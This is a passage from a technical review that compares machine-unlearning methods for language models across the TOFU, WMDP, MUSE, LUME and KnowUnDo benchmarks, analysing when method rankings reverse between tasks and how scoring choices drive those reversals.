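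Fan and colleagues' tables contain no ranking reversal. Of the methods discussed here, they ran only SimNPO and NPO on every benchmark, and SimNPO matched or beat NPO on each. They didn't test RMU on TOFU or MUSE, or gradient difference on WMDP, so their results can't show whether RMU's strength on weapons knowledge extends to author profiles or copyrighted text.

### Author profiles under common conditions

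Dorna and colleagues fill part of that gap by running RMU on TOFU. They compare eight methods on Llama-3.2-1B, each with an allotment of 27 tuning trials, at removing 10% of the authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three others:

- **Forgetting** combines four measures of how far the model can still produce or recognise the answers, including extraction strength and the truth ratio.
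- **Privacy** measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained reference under four membership inference attacks.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a fluency check, in which a classifier looks for gibberish in the model's answers to prompts about the forgotten authors.

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method, ROSU, against the same eight methods and a few others, using the same software, base model and scoring. Each cell below gives the overall score, then the forgetting, privacy and utility scores in brackets.

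| Method | Dorna and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.58 (0.31, 1.00, 0.99) | 0.61 (0.35, 1.00, 0.99) |
| SimNPO | 0.53 (0.32, 0.63, 1.00) | 0.49 (0.36, 0.44, 0.99) |
| RMU | 0.52 (0.47, 0.50, 0.61) | 0.54 (0.48, 0.53, 0.62) |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 (0.27, 0.48, 0.78) | 0.44 (0.30, 0.46, 0.79) |
| NPO | 0.15 (0.52, 0.06, 0.99) | 0.02 (0.52, 0.01, 0.97) |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 (0.97, 0.003, 0.79) | 0.00 (0.99, 0.00, 0.77) |
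| UAM | not run | 0.50 (0.38, 0.62, 0.57) |
| ROSU | not run | 0.58 (0.38, 0.74, 0.82) |

SimNPO and RMU swap ranks between the two papers. Dorna and colleagues have SimNPO ahead by 0.01 (about 0.005 if one recomputes the mean from its parts), and Cai and colleagues have RMU ahead by 0.05. Most of the change comes from SimNPO's privacy score, which drops from 0.63 to 0.44. The retrained reference's scores also changed, so the two set-ups probably differed in something other than the unlearning methods, even though the task and base model were the same. A gap of 0.05 on this measure is therefore too small to rank two methods, and SimNPO and RMU are tied on TOFU.

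The rest of the order changes less. Kendall's tau between the two papers' rankings is 0.75 over the eight methods that both ran. In both papers, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL score at least 0.27 higher than the other five, and gradient difference comes last. The privacy scores lower the ranks of NPO and gradient difference, and the table's order is very different without them.

### RMU against NPO

Results on TOFU's author profiles give mixed evidence that RMU is a specialist in hazard tasks. A specialist should fall behind on this benchmark, but by overall score RMU shares first place among the older methods and easily beats NPO. However, NPO beats RMU on both forgetting and utility in both papers. It forgets slightly more (0.52 against 0.47 or 0.48) and keeps nearly all the utility, while RMU loses almost 40%.

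The order on WMDP is the opposite. Yang, Zhong and colleagues give both methods a retain term, and the two end up with nearly equal general knowledge, which makes the comparison unusually clean:

| Method | Biology run: WMDP accuracy | Biology run: MMLU | Cyber run: WMDP accuracy | Cyber run: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 58.1% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.9% | 57.2% | 26.9% | 57.8% |
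| NPO with KL retain term | 63.2% | 57.7% | 39.6% | 57.1% |

RMU removes most of the biology knowledge, while NPO removes almost none. On cybersecurity, RMU leads by 13 points. NPO can remove more knowledge than this, as Fan and colleagues' result of 26% on biology shows, but in that case it also lowered the MMLU score by 15 points.

This is the best-supported reversal between weapons knowledge and author profiles. The gaps are large, and the TOFU half holds on three base models. Two of these, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, come from Wang and colleagues, who found that at equal retention NPO left much less that could be extracted than RMU did when removing 1% of the authors. Their measure also has no fluency component. The WMDP half is weaker because it comes entirely from Zephyr-7B. RMU scores between 31% and 32% on biology there in every paper that reports it, although some papers may have copied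 the figure. NPO's score ranges from 26% to 63% depending on who ran it and how. NPO's retain term also differs between the tasks, with the ordinary loss on TOFU and the KL term in Yang, Zhong and colleagues' WMDP runs. The direction of the reversal looks sound, but nobody has tuned NPO on WMDP as thoroughly as on TOFU, where it had 27 trials, and part of the gap may come from that. The reversal also depends on leaving privacy out of the TOFU score.

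### RMU against SimNPO and UAM

RMU and SimNPO swap places between WMDP and TOFU on both forgetting and retained ability. On WMDP, SimNPO removes more of the targeted knowledge, but RMU scores nine points higher on MMLU. On TOFU, RMU removes more, but SimNPO's utility is higher by 0.39 in one paper and 0.37 in the other. Their overall ranking does not reverse, because RMU has the better balance on WMDP and the two methods tie on TOFU.

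The flip in utility is much larger than the noise, but the comparison does not meet the matched-utility condition, because each time the method that forgot more also damaged the model more. The task may affect the two methods differently, or the experimenters may only have stopped each method at a different point on its trade-off between forgetting and utility. The utility scores also measure different things. RMU disturbs the hidden state, which probably produces gibberish on forget-set text. The fluency check on TOFU penalises this, whereas MMLU has no questions about the forget set. Neither paper separates fluency from the rest of the utility score for RMU, so this explanation is a guess.

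Cai and colleagues also report a reversal between RMU and UAM (unlearning-aware minimisation). At each step, UAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, computes the retain gradient at that shifted point, and uses it to update the model. That shift can also raise the retain loss. ROSU removes the harmful part of it. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the forget and retain losses and $\rho$ for the length of the shift, ROSU uses

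$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert},\qquad q=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

Subtracting the second term from $g_f$ leaves a direction in which, to a first approximation, the retain loss does not change. ROSU then takes a longer step in the same direction to make the model forget.

On WMDP, Cai and colleagues add up the change in MMLU and the distances of biology and cybersecurity accuracy from 25%, so lower is better. UAM scores 0.077 and RMU 0.101, whereas on TOFU RMU leads UAM by 0.54 to 0.50. Neither gap is convincing evidence that the ranking reverses. The TOFU gap of 0.04 is smaller than the gap between SimNPO and RMU, which the earlier paper ranks in the opposite order. It is also no larger than the effect of changing one setting on a related method, since ROSU's overall score moves between 0.56 and 0.60 when Cai and colleagues vary $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.5.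 On WMDP, UAM's advantage comes mostly from biology, where it scores 29.3% and RMU scores 31.0%. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, which gives an accuracy near 30% a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 1.7-point difference could be luck. The two benchmarks also use different base models, and the WMDP runs use a version of UAM that works on hidden states.

ROSU ranks first on both tasks in these tables, with 0.58 on TOFU and 0.054 on WMDP. However, these results come from ROSU's own developers, who repeated their image experiments across seeds but report no spread for the language experiments.

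### Copyrighted books and weapons knowledge

None of these papers runs RMU on copyrighted text. Yang, Zhong and colleagues leave it out of their book experiments because it requires choosing layers, and they had no established choice for the other base models. They do run several other methods on both the Harry Potter novels and WMDP.

Unlike MUSE-Books, the book task starts from models as released, which already contain knowledge of the novels from pretraining. Training uses the full text of the series, and testing uses MUSE's 100 questions plus 400 more. MMLU measures utility on both tasks, and the main comparison uses no retain data.

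All the newer methods here reweight gradient ascent token by token. WGA gives more weight to tokens that the model still finds likely. SatImp does so too, and adds a weight for tokens that matter more to the answer. In CALIBURN, the method that the paper proposes, the weight on a token is

$$w=\beta\,\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the token. With $\beta=1$ the weight is simply $p$. With $\beta=2$, a token at 90% counts 81 times as much as one at 10%, so training concentrates on what the model still knows and leaves the rest alone.

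The combined score adds the points lost on the forget set to the change in MMLU, which is usually negative. Each cell gives the forget-set score, then MMLU, then the combined score in brackets. (The combined scores follow from the other two figures, which two of the printed ones do not.)

| Method | WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | WMDP cyber, Zephyr-7B | Harry Potter, Llama-3.2-3B | Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-7B |
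|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 / 58.1 | 44.0 / 58.1 | 40.0 / 60.5 | 46.3 / 71.8 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 / 51.4 (28.6) | 28.7 / 53.0 (10.2) | 2.3 / 52.2 (29.4) | 0.8 / 66.6 (40.3) |
| SimNPO | 27.1 / 47.4 (25.9) | 34.2 / 54.3 (5.9) | 6.9 / 51.8 (24.5) | 25.2 / 71.4 (20.7) |
| SatImp | 24.3 / 26.3 (7.6) | 29.8 / 53.0 (9.1) | 0.0 / 41.8 (21.4) | 3.0 / 70.1 (41.6) |
| WGA | 24.6 / 23.3 (4.3) | 26.1 / 41.3 (1.1) | 2.1 / 50.4 (27.9) | 13.1 / 69.5 (30.9) |
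| NPO | 62.7 / 56.9 (−0.2) | 36.9 / 55.3 (4.4) | 25.2 / 54.8 (9.1) | 22.9 / 71.3 (22.9) |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.3 (6.2) | 33.8 / 48.8 (0.9) | 0.0 / 24.9 (4.4) | not run |

A model that has lost all its knowledge and guesses at every question would get a combined score of 5.6 on biology, higher than NPO, which leaves the original model almost intact. Gradient ascent, WGA and SatImp all produce roughly such a model on biology, so their ranking there means little.

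WGA and SimNPO give the clearest reversal in the table. WGA leads on the novels by 3 points with Llama and 10 with Qwen, but trails on weapons knowledge by 22 points in biology and 5 in cybersecurity. Neither method uses retain data on either task, and the order on the novels holds on both base models. Most published reversals have less support. But Yang, Zhong and colleagues report no repeated runs and don't say how many settings they tried for each method. A second epoch raises SimNPO's combined score on biology from 7.7 to 25.9 and lowers it on cybersecurity from 5.9 to −10.8, and both changes are much larger than WGA's three-point lead with Llama.

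WGA forgets more than SimNPO in all four columns, and SimNPO keeps more MMLU in all four, so the reversal appears only in the combined score. With Llama, WGA's MMLU score is 1.4 points below SimNPO's on the novels and 24 points below on biology, even though WGA's lead in forgetting is smaller on biology. The cause is uncertain. WGA's stronger unlearning may do more damage to MMLU on the hazard task, or WGA may have needed a gentler setting on biology.

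The evidence does not establish that the change of task made SatImp and SimNPO swap places. SatImp trails SimNPO on the novels with Llama and leads it on cybersecurity, but with Qwen it also leads on the novels, by 21 points. NPO and SimNPO also swap on the novels when the base model changes, though the gap with Qwen is only 2 points. Among the five methods other than gradient ascent, tau between the two book columns is 0.20, compared with 0.60 between the Llama book column and the biology column. Five methods are too few to make much of either number, but changing the base model on one task disturbed the order at least as much as changing the task and the base model together.

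Gradient difference is harder to assess on these tasks because Yang, Zhong and colleagues test only a similar method, gradient ascent with the KL retain term. That method forgets almost nothing on either task. NPO with the same retain term has a higher combined score on the novels (5.4 to 1.4) and a lower one on cybersecurity (3.4 to 5.4). These gaps are too fragile to count as a reversal, because NPO's lead on the novels disappears on MUSE's own 100 questions, where gradient ascent forgets slightly more, and gradient ascent's lead on cybersecurity depends on MMLU having risen above its starting value.

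### CALIBURN and WGA on author profiles

Yang, Zhong and colleagues also test WGA, SatImp and CALIBURN on TOFU, this time with a retain loss for every method. CALIBURN leads WGA in all four columns of the table above, but on TOFU, where the base model is Phi-1.5, it does worse:

| Authors removed | WGA: extraction strength | WGA: utility | CALIBURN: extraction strength | CALIBURN: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
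| 1% | 0.008 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 0.492 |
| 5% | 0.023 | 0.517 | 0.017 | 0.417 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.516 | 0.026 | 0.484 |

WGA and CALIBURN have similar extraction strength, where lower is better, but WGA keeps more utility at every forget-set size. At 5%, WGA also passes TOFU's forget-quality test, with a p-value above 0.05, while CALIBURN fails it.

A fair comparison on copyrighted text also requires both methods to have a retain term. With the KL term on Llama-3.2-3B, both finish at 59.5% MMLU, but CALIBURN scores 0 on the novels and WGA scores 13.3. On Mistral-NeMo-12B, the scores are 0 and 34.4, with MMLU almost equal. The book half of this reversal therefore holds by a wide margin on two base models at matched utility.

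The TOFU half of the evidence comes from one small base model with no repeated runs, and published work with TOFU gives reason to distrust single runs. WGA also had an advantage there, since Yang, Zhong and colleagues used the settings its inventors had published for TOFU. But they had every reason to find good settings for their own method, and they still report that it did worse than WGA, with lower utility for all three sizes of forget set. That makes the reversal more credible than the usual result, in which a new method wins every comparison its inventors report. Confirming it would require running both methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, over several seeds and with an equal search for each method's settings.

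## News, books and personal records

The ranking of unlearning methods can change even between two kinds of copyrighted text. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues ran the same eight methods on BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels and scored both in the same way, so the two rankings can be compared directly.

### The original MUSE results

In this table, GDR marks the ordinary retain loss and KLR marks the KL retain term. Lower scores are better for verbatim and knowledge memory, higher scores are better for retained knowledge, and the ideal privacy score is zero.

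| Method | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: retained | News: privacy | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: retained | Books: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 |
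| Gradient ascent, GDR | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −26.5 |
| Gradient ascent, KLR | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 |
| NPO, GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | −30.8 |
| NPO, KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | −57.5 |
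| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5 |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO wreck the model on both corpora. Among the other six methods, Who's Harry Potter removes the most knowledge on News and the least on Books, so its ranking against each of the other five reverses. It also cuts retained knowledge by almost half on News, but by about three points on Books. This is what one would expect if the chosen subtraction strength was too high for the news articles and too low for the novels. The table does show these reversals, but they fall far short of meeting the matched-utility condition.

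The ranking of NPO's two retain terms also reverses between News and Books. On News, the KL version forgets slightly more knowledge than the GDR version (49.0 against 54.6) and also retains more. On Books, the GDR version forgets everything that the questions test, while the KL version still scores 25.0. The Books gap is large, but the News gap is under six points and comes from a single run, so the evidence for the News ranking is weak. Gradient ascent and NPO with the KL term also swap ranks, but the gaps of 1.2 and 3.1 points are too small to count as a reversal.

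Across the six working methods, Kendall's tau between the news and novel rankings is −0.13 for knowledge memory and 0.60 for retained knowledge. The methods' ranking is therefore more consistent between the two corpora for preserving knowledge than for forgetting it.

Little of this can be attributed to the text itself, because the base models differ (Llama-2-7B for News, ICLM-7B for Books) and so does the depth of memorisation. Before unlearning, the Books model continues passages from the novels almost word for word (99.8), while the News model scores only 58.4 on its articles.

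The stopping rule adds another difference, because it ends a run once retained knowledge falls below the retrained reference. On Books the model starts at 66.9 and the reference scores 74.5, so a run ends after one epoch unless that epoch raises the score by at least 7.6 points. On News the model starts only 0.2 points above the reference. Most runs on either corpus therefore probably lasted one epoch, which contains more text for the novels than for the articles. This could be why gradient ascent with GDR does more damage on Books, though nobody has tested it.

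In the paper's table, task vectors leave verbatim memory almost unchanged, at 57.2 on News and 99.7 on Books, although the introduction describes them, along with NPO, as especially effective at removing memorised text.

### Why a score of zero is a collapse

On News, plain gradient ascent and plain NPO score 0 for verbatim memory, knowledge memory and retained knowledge. A program that returned an empty answer to every prompt would get the same scores. The retrained reference still scores 33.1 on questions about the articles, so a successful method should score near 33 on those questions and near 55 on questions about retained knowledge.

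*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse to the direction of each update, which depends only on the forget set. Nothing in the update corrects the weights when the model stops working on other text. Plain NPO's updates eventually shrink, but it also lacks a retain term to protect the rest of the model.

Lee and colleagues found that adding the KL retain term on News raises retained knowledge from 0 to 44.8 for gradient ascent and from 0 to 45.4 for NPO, but verbatim memory also returns to about 27. They also found that gradient ascent, NPO and their variants all lose more utility as the News forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Pang and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU's smallest forget set of 40 questions, with Llama-2-7B, the same model used on News, and model utility fell only from 0.624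 to 0.599. Gradient ascent can therefore leave a working model if it has little to remove and stops early.

The privacy score can make a broken model look good. Gradient ascent scores 5.2 on News, the best result in the column and just outside the ±5 that Lee and colleagues count as success. They report an AUC of 0.47 for the retrained reference, so 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.49. At that level the attacker is close to guessing, but only because the model no longer predicts any text well.

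On Books, the same broken method scores −25. If the attacker is guessing there too, the reference's AUC must be near 0.67. That would mean an attacker can distinguish the novels from the holdout text even when the model never trained on the novels. Lee and colleagues warn that such built-in differences can occur. The same privacy score may therefore mean different things on the two corpora.

### Newer comparisons of news and novels

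*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports Llama-2-7B as the base model for both corpora, which removes the main objection to the 2024 comparison. It tunes each method's own settings, then runs every method for 10 epochs with a retain loss. It adds PDU (primal-dual unlearning), which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, to the familiar methods.

The paper measures forgetting as progress towards the retrained reference. For a measure $m$,

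$$\text{Prog}(m)=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{|m(f_{\text{unlearn}})-m(f_{\text{start}})|}{|m(f_{\text{retrain}})-m(f_{\text{start}})|}\right)$$

where $f_{\text{start}}$ is the model before unlearning. The forget score is the harmonic mean of this quantity over four measures, three of them about reproducing text and one about answering questions. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the forget score and retained knowledge. Because progress stops counting at 1, a method loses nothing by overshooting the reference. The scores without the paper's own extra loss term are these:

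| Method | News: forget | News: retained | News: combined | Books: forget | Books: retained | Books: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.624 | 0.454 | 0.526 | 0.368 | 0.523 | 0.432 |
| UNDIAL | 0.840 | 0.363 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.631 | 0.361 |
| RMU | 0.559 | 0.462 | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.617 | 0.689 |
| PDU | 0.744 | 0.353 | 0.479 | 1.000 | 0.445 | 0.616 |
| Gradient difference | 0.486 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.313 | 0.599 | 0.411 |
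| SimNPO | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.942 | 0.609 | 0.740 |

SimNPO comes last on News and first on Books, and tau between the two columns of combined scores is −0.33. The reversal is clearest against NPO, which SimNPO beats by 0.31 on Books but trails by 0.064 on News, where the two retain nearly the same amount. The paper does not repeat these runs, but a rerun of SimNPO on TOFU from the publicly released starting model gives one indication of the noise, with the combined score moving from 0.713 to 0.688. The News gap is more than twice that 0.025 difference, and the Books gap is far larger.

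The Books half, however, depends on what counts as forgetting. SimNPO almost eliminates verbatim continuation of the novels (0.003, against 0.307 for NPO), but it answers more questions about them (0.336 against 0.203). The forget score favours SimNPO because it combines three measures of text reproduction with only one of question answering. For the novels, a publisher worried about copied passages would prefer SimNPO, while someone who wants the model to forget the plot might prefer NPO.

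The paper offers an explanation for SimNPO's weakness on News and partly tests it. The forget and retain sets of MUSE-News are random samples of the same kind of article, so the model may store them similarly. After SimNPO has run, the spread of hidden states within the two sets is 92 times the distance between their centres on News, and 0.04 times on Books. Adding a loss that pushes the two groups of hidden states apart cuts the News ratio to 11 and raises SimNPO's News score from 0.461 to 0.572, which puts it first. The paper adds this loss to five methods in all. With it, SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference second on both corpora, and tau for the five methods rises from −0.4 to 0.4.

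But the extra loss also makes SimNPO forget much more strongly. Its privacy score on News goes from −91 (barely unlearned) to +89 (heavily over-unlearned), so stronger forgetting may explain part of the gain. The paper separates the two effects on TOFU, by training with the extra loss first and then unlearning without it, but not on News.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compare eleven methods on both corpora, again with Llama-2-7B. They measure forgetting and retention by novel-entity recall, which is based on the entities in a model's answers rather than the overlap in wording. Higher is better in every column below. The paper does not print the combined figures, which are the harmonic means of the forget and retain scores.

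| Method | News: forget | News: retained | News: combined | Books: forget | Books: retained | Books: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.908 | 0.604 | 0.73 | 0.741 | 0.588 | 0.66 |
| SatImp | 0.591 | 0.706 | 0.64 | 0.769 | 0.501 | 0.61 |
| WGA | 0.570 | 0.706 | 0.63 | 0.765 | 0.511 | 0.61 |
| Gradient difference | 0.501 | 0.693 | 0.58 | 0.593 | 0.642 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 0.491 | 0.622 | 0.55 | 0.670 | 0.504 | 0.58 |
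| RMU | 0.892 | 0.394 | 0.55 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.420 | 0.606 | 0.50 | 0.748 | 0.339 | 0.47 |
| UNDIAL | 0.376 | 0.640 | 0.47 | 0.704 | 0.535 | 0.61 |
| DPO | 0.487 | 0.453 | 0.47 | 0.808 | 0.370 | 0.51 |
| PDU | 0.901 | 0.201 | 0.33 | 0.965 | 0.154 | 0.27 |
| CEU | 0.185 | 0.629 | 0.29 | 0.601 | 0.479 | 0.53 |

NPO leads on both News and Books, and tau over the eleven methods is 0.45. Some pairs of methods still change order between the two corpora. CEU trails PDU slightly on News but beats it by 0.27 on Books. RMU beats PDU by 0.22 on News but loses to it by at least that much on Books, where RMU's retained score is zero.

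RMU's result on Books looks like another collapse, and a third measure in the paper supports that reading. Tiwary and colleagues ask whether a company could show a user that it had deleted the user's data. For each text they average, over its tokens, the fall in log-probability between the original and unlearned models:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\big[\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

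They then test how well $G$ separates the forget set from the retain set, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. NPO scores 0.989 on News and 0.999 on Books. RMU scores 0.977 on News but 0.529 on Books, so it changed the encyclopedia pages about as much as the novels. But in the contrastive paper, RMU keeps 0.617 of retained knowledge on Books and finishes second. A poor choice of layer or steering strength would be enough to produce this difference.

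NPO ranks first among the six shared methods on News in both newer papers, but the papers' Books rankings differ. Tau between their Books orders for those six methods is −0.33, the same as between the News and Books orders in the contrastive paper. Changing the research group, along with its tuning and measures, therefore alters the order as much as changing from news to novels. The SimNPO–NPO reversal is also absent from Tiwary and colleagues' results, where NPO leads SimNPO on Books.

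The 2024 ranking of gradient difference and NPO does not hold in the two newer papers. All three papers tested gradient difference (Lee and colleagues' gradient ascent with GDR) and NPO with the ordinary retain loss. On News, gradient difference forgot more than NPO and retained less in 2024, but in both newer papers NPO forgets more and gradient difference retains slightly more. On Books, the 2024 versions of both methods forgot everything that the questions tested, and gradient difference kept 10.7 points of retained knowledge to NPO's 22.8. In both newer papers, gradient difference keeps more than NPO, at around 0.6. Plain gradient ascent, which scored zero everywhere in 2024, retains 0.606 on News in Tiwary and colleagues' test. Because the base model, training settings and measures all changed, the results can't show which change reversed the order.

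Some privacy rankings also reverse between News and Books. Tiwary and colleagues have an attacker look for odd features in the model's answers to forget-set questions, and they give a method a higher score the less well the attack works. NPO has the lowest score of the eleven methods on News (0.679) and the highest on Books (0.902). DPO scores 0.206 higher than NPO on News and 0.057 lower on Books.

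Tiwary and colleagues also add their own procedure, which generates answers from the original model and rejects those with a high $G$, to every method. On average, it lowers retention from 0.569 to 0.380 on News and from 0.420 to 0.400 on Books. They suggest this happens because the forget and retain sets share too many entities and phrases, and because MUSE has as much forget data as retain data. They test neither explanation, and by Lee and colleagues' token counts, the ratio of forget to retain data is about 1 to 2 for News and 2 to 1 for Books.

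### Stories and biographies in one model

Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) built *LUME*, a benchmark that combines creative writing and personal data, for an unlearning competition at SemEval-2025. They fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on all three tasks together, so a difference in base model cannot explain any change in how methods rank between LUME's tasks.

| Task | Forget documents | Retain documents | Source |
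|---|---|---|---|
| Short novels | 199 | 194 | Stories of 150 to 200 words, written by the language model Mixtral 8x7B |
| Synthetic biographies | 203 | 202 | Invented people with personal identifiers |
| Public biographies | 295 | 294 | Wikipedia |

The researchers chose each story's genre, character names and places at random, and Mixtral then wrote the text. Two of the researchers read each story and discarded those that resembled earlier ones. They used invented stories because real books are described across the web, so a model could unlearn the Harry Potter novels and still know their plot from an encyclopedia.

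Each synthetic biography contains a name, a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number from a range that the government never issues. The public biographies come from a collection in OLMo's pretraining data, so the model had been trained on information about these people before the fine-tuning.

Ramakrishna and colleagues cut each document at a random point in its second half and use ROUGE to compare the model's continuation with the original. They also ask questions about the document that have short factual answers, such as a person's date of birth, and require an exact match.

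They compare gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL retain term, and NPO, each for 10 epochs. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the first three methods drive both scores to zero on the forget and retain sets of all three tasks. Gradient difference then recovers some of the retain set as training continues, because its retain loss trains the model on that material again. NPO keeps more than the others, but its scores also drift towards zero. MMLU scores follow a similar pattern, falling most with gradient ascent, then the KL version, gradient difference and NPO.

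The model loses some tasks more readily than others, but the paper reports no change in the order of methods between stories and biographies. It shows results by task only as curves, without a table of values, so small swaps in rank could exist. However, three of the four methods end at zero, which leaves little room for the ranking to change.

The membership attack uses only the public biographies and compares the model's loss on those in the forget set with its loss on similar biographies that the model had not seen. Before unlearning, the attack succeeds every time. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the KL version reduce its success rate to 50%, the same as guessing. Gradient difference pushes the rate below 50% after the seventh epoch, which is over-unlearning. The attack still succeeds at a high rate against NPO after 10 epochs, and Ramakrishna and colleagues conclude that NPO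 doesn't truly remove the information.

That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is unfair to NPO. The models produced by the three methods that defeat the attack had by then lost everything the tests measure, and gradient ascent on MUSE-News shows that a ruined model can score well on privacy. NPO could be more exposed because its model still partly works. Telling whether this is so would require comparing the methods at equal retained knowledge. The attack also can't show whether NPO exposes personal records more than creative text, because it leaves out the stories and the synthetic biographies. On MUSE-News, plain NPO had the opposite problem and over-unlearned.

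### Private facts against copyrighted books

The clearest reversal between personal data and copyrighted text comes from KnowUnDo. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark to test whether a method can remove some facts about a subject while keeping others. The private half covers 60 invented authors. A model must forget each author's parents, email and address (510 questions) but keep the name, genre, birth details and awards (549 questions). The copyright half covers 30 popular books. The model must lose the ability to rewrite or extend a book (477 requests) but still review it, recommend it and give basic facts about it (1,113 requests). Tian and colleagues based these distinctions on US copyright law and on Californian and European privacy law.

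They fine-tune the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on each half. Unlearn success is how often the model's top prediction is wrong on the forget set, and retention success is how often it is right on the retain set. One of their methods, adversarial samples, replaces each true token with the wrong token the model rates most likely, then trains on the result. Their own method, MemFlex, compares the gradients of the forget and retain sets and updates only the parts of the model where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient.

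Gradient ascent with a KL term forgets almost everything on both the copyright and privacy halves, but it keeps 64.1% of the material it should retain on copyright and only 2.3% on privacy. Adversarial samples are mediocre on both, forgetting 54.6% and keeping 66.4% on copyright, and forgetting 46.2% and keeping 55.8% on privacy.

Kim and Han (2025) later reran these methods in *GRAIL* on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, this time removing private and copyrighted material together from the same model. The table gives the harmonic mean of unlearn success and retention success.

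| Method | Tian and colleagues, Llama: private | Tian and colleagues, Llama: copyright | Kim and Han, Llama: private | Kim and Han, Llama: copyright | Kim and Han, Qwen: private | Kim and Han, Qwen: copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 4.5 | 77.9 | 1.7 | 86.8 | 3.1 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial samples | 50.6 | 59.9 | 48.3 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 61.0 |
| Gradient difference | 76.3 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 87.4 | 72.0 | 87.2 |
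| MemFlex | 82.4 | 89.0 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 80.6 | 89.6 |

Adversarial samples beat gradient ascent with the KL term by more than 45 points on private facts in every experiment and lose to it by 18 points or more on copyright. Few reversals in this literature are as well supported. Two research groups found it, it holds on two base models, and each experiment uses the same released model for both comparisons. In Tian and colleagues' run, the two methods also have nearly equal retention in the copyright comparison. None of the experiments repeated seeds, but chance is unlikely to produce six gaps this wide. The remaining doubt is about tuning, since a weaker setting might have prevented the KL version's poor result on private facts.

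Tian and colleagues describe the trends on copyright as similar to those on privacy, which is true for most methods. However, gradient difference and the KL version tie on copyright in their run, while gradient difference leads by more than 70 points on private facts. MemFlex leads all three rivals in every column. Kim and Han wanted their own method to win, so their figures are useful support for MemFlex.

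Retention success also overstates how well these models still work. On the copyright half, the KL version gets 64% of retained predictions right, yet its perplexity on the same material is around ten million. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and 1 means perfect prediction, so the model must give some of the correct tokens almost no probability. Tian and colleagues also put a routine instruction to be a helpful assistant before the private questions. That alone made the gradient difference model's performance drop sharply and turned some of its answers into nonsense.

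Kim and Han suggest that the KL version fails on private facts because removing copyrighted material at the same time disturbs them. But when Tian and colleagues removed private facts alone, retention still fell to 2.3% on Llama and 0.1% on Qwen, which rules this out as the main cause. A shortage of retain data is not a convincing explanation either. Tian and colleagues' copyright half has more than twice as many retained items as forgotten ones, while the numbers for privacy are roughly equal, but Kim and Han balanced the two sets and the gap remained.

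The retained private facts may be more closely related to the forgotten ones, since an invented author's awards and address come from the same short profile. The model also learned about those authors only during fine-tuning, whereas its earlier training probably included the books. Neither paper varies one of these factors while holding the other fixed, so both explanations are conjecture.

Kim and Han tested consecutive requests to remove private facts and copyrighted material. Removing private facts first left the model with 66.9% of the private facts it was supposed to keep, while the opposite order left 47.3%. Removing copyrighted material alone lowered this share by 15 points.

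## How the definition of success changes the order

On TOFU's author profiles, the same RMU model ranks below the same NPO model if the score covers only forgetting and utility, and above it if the score also covers privacy. Benchmarks for weapons knowledge, author profiles and copyrighted text deliberately define success differently, so changing the task usually changes the scoring too. The change in scoring alone may be enough to reorder the methods.

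### What each task counts as success

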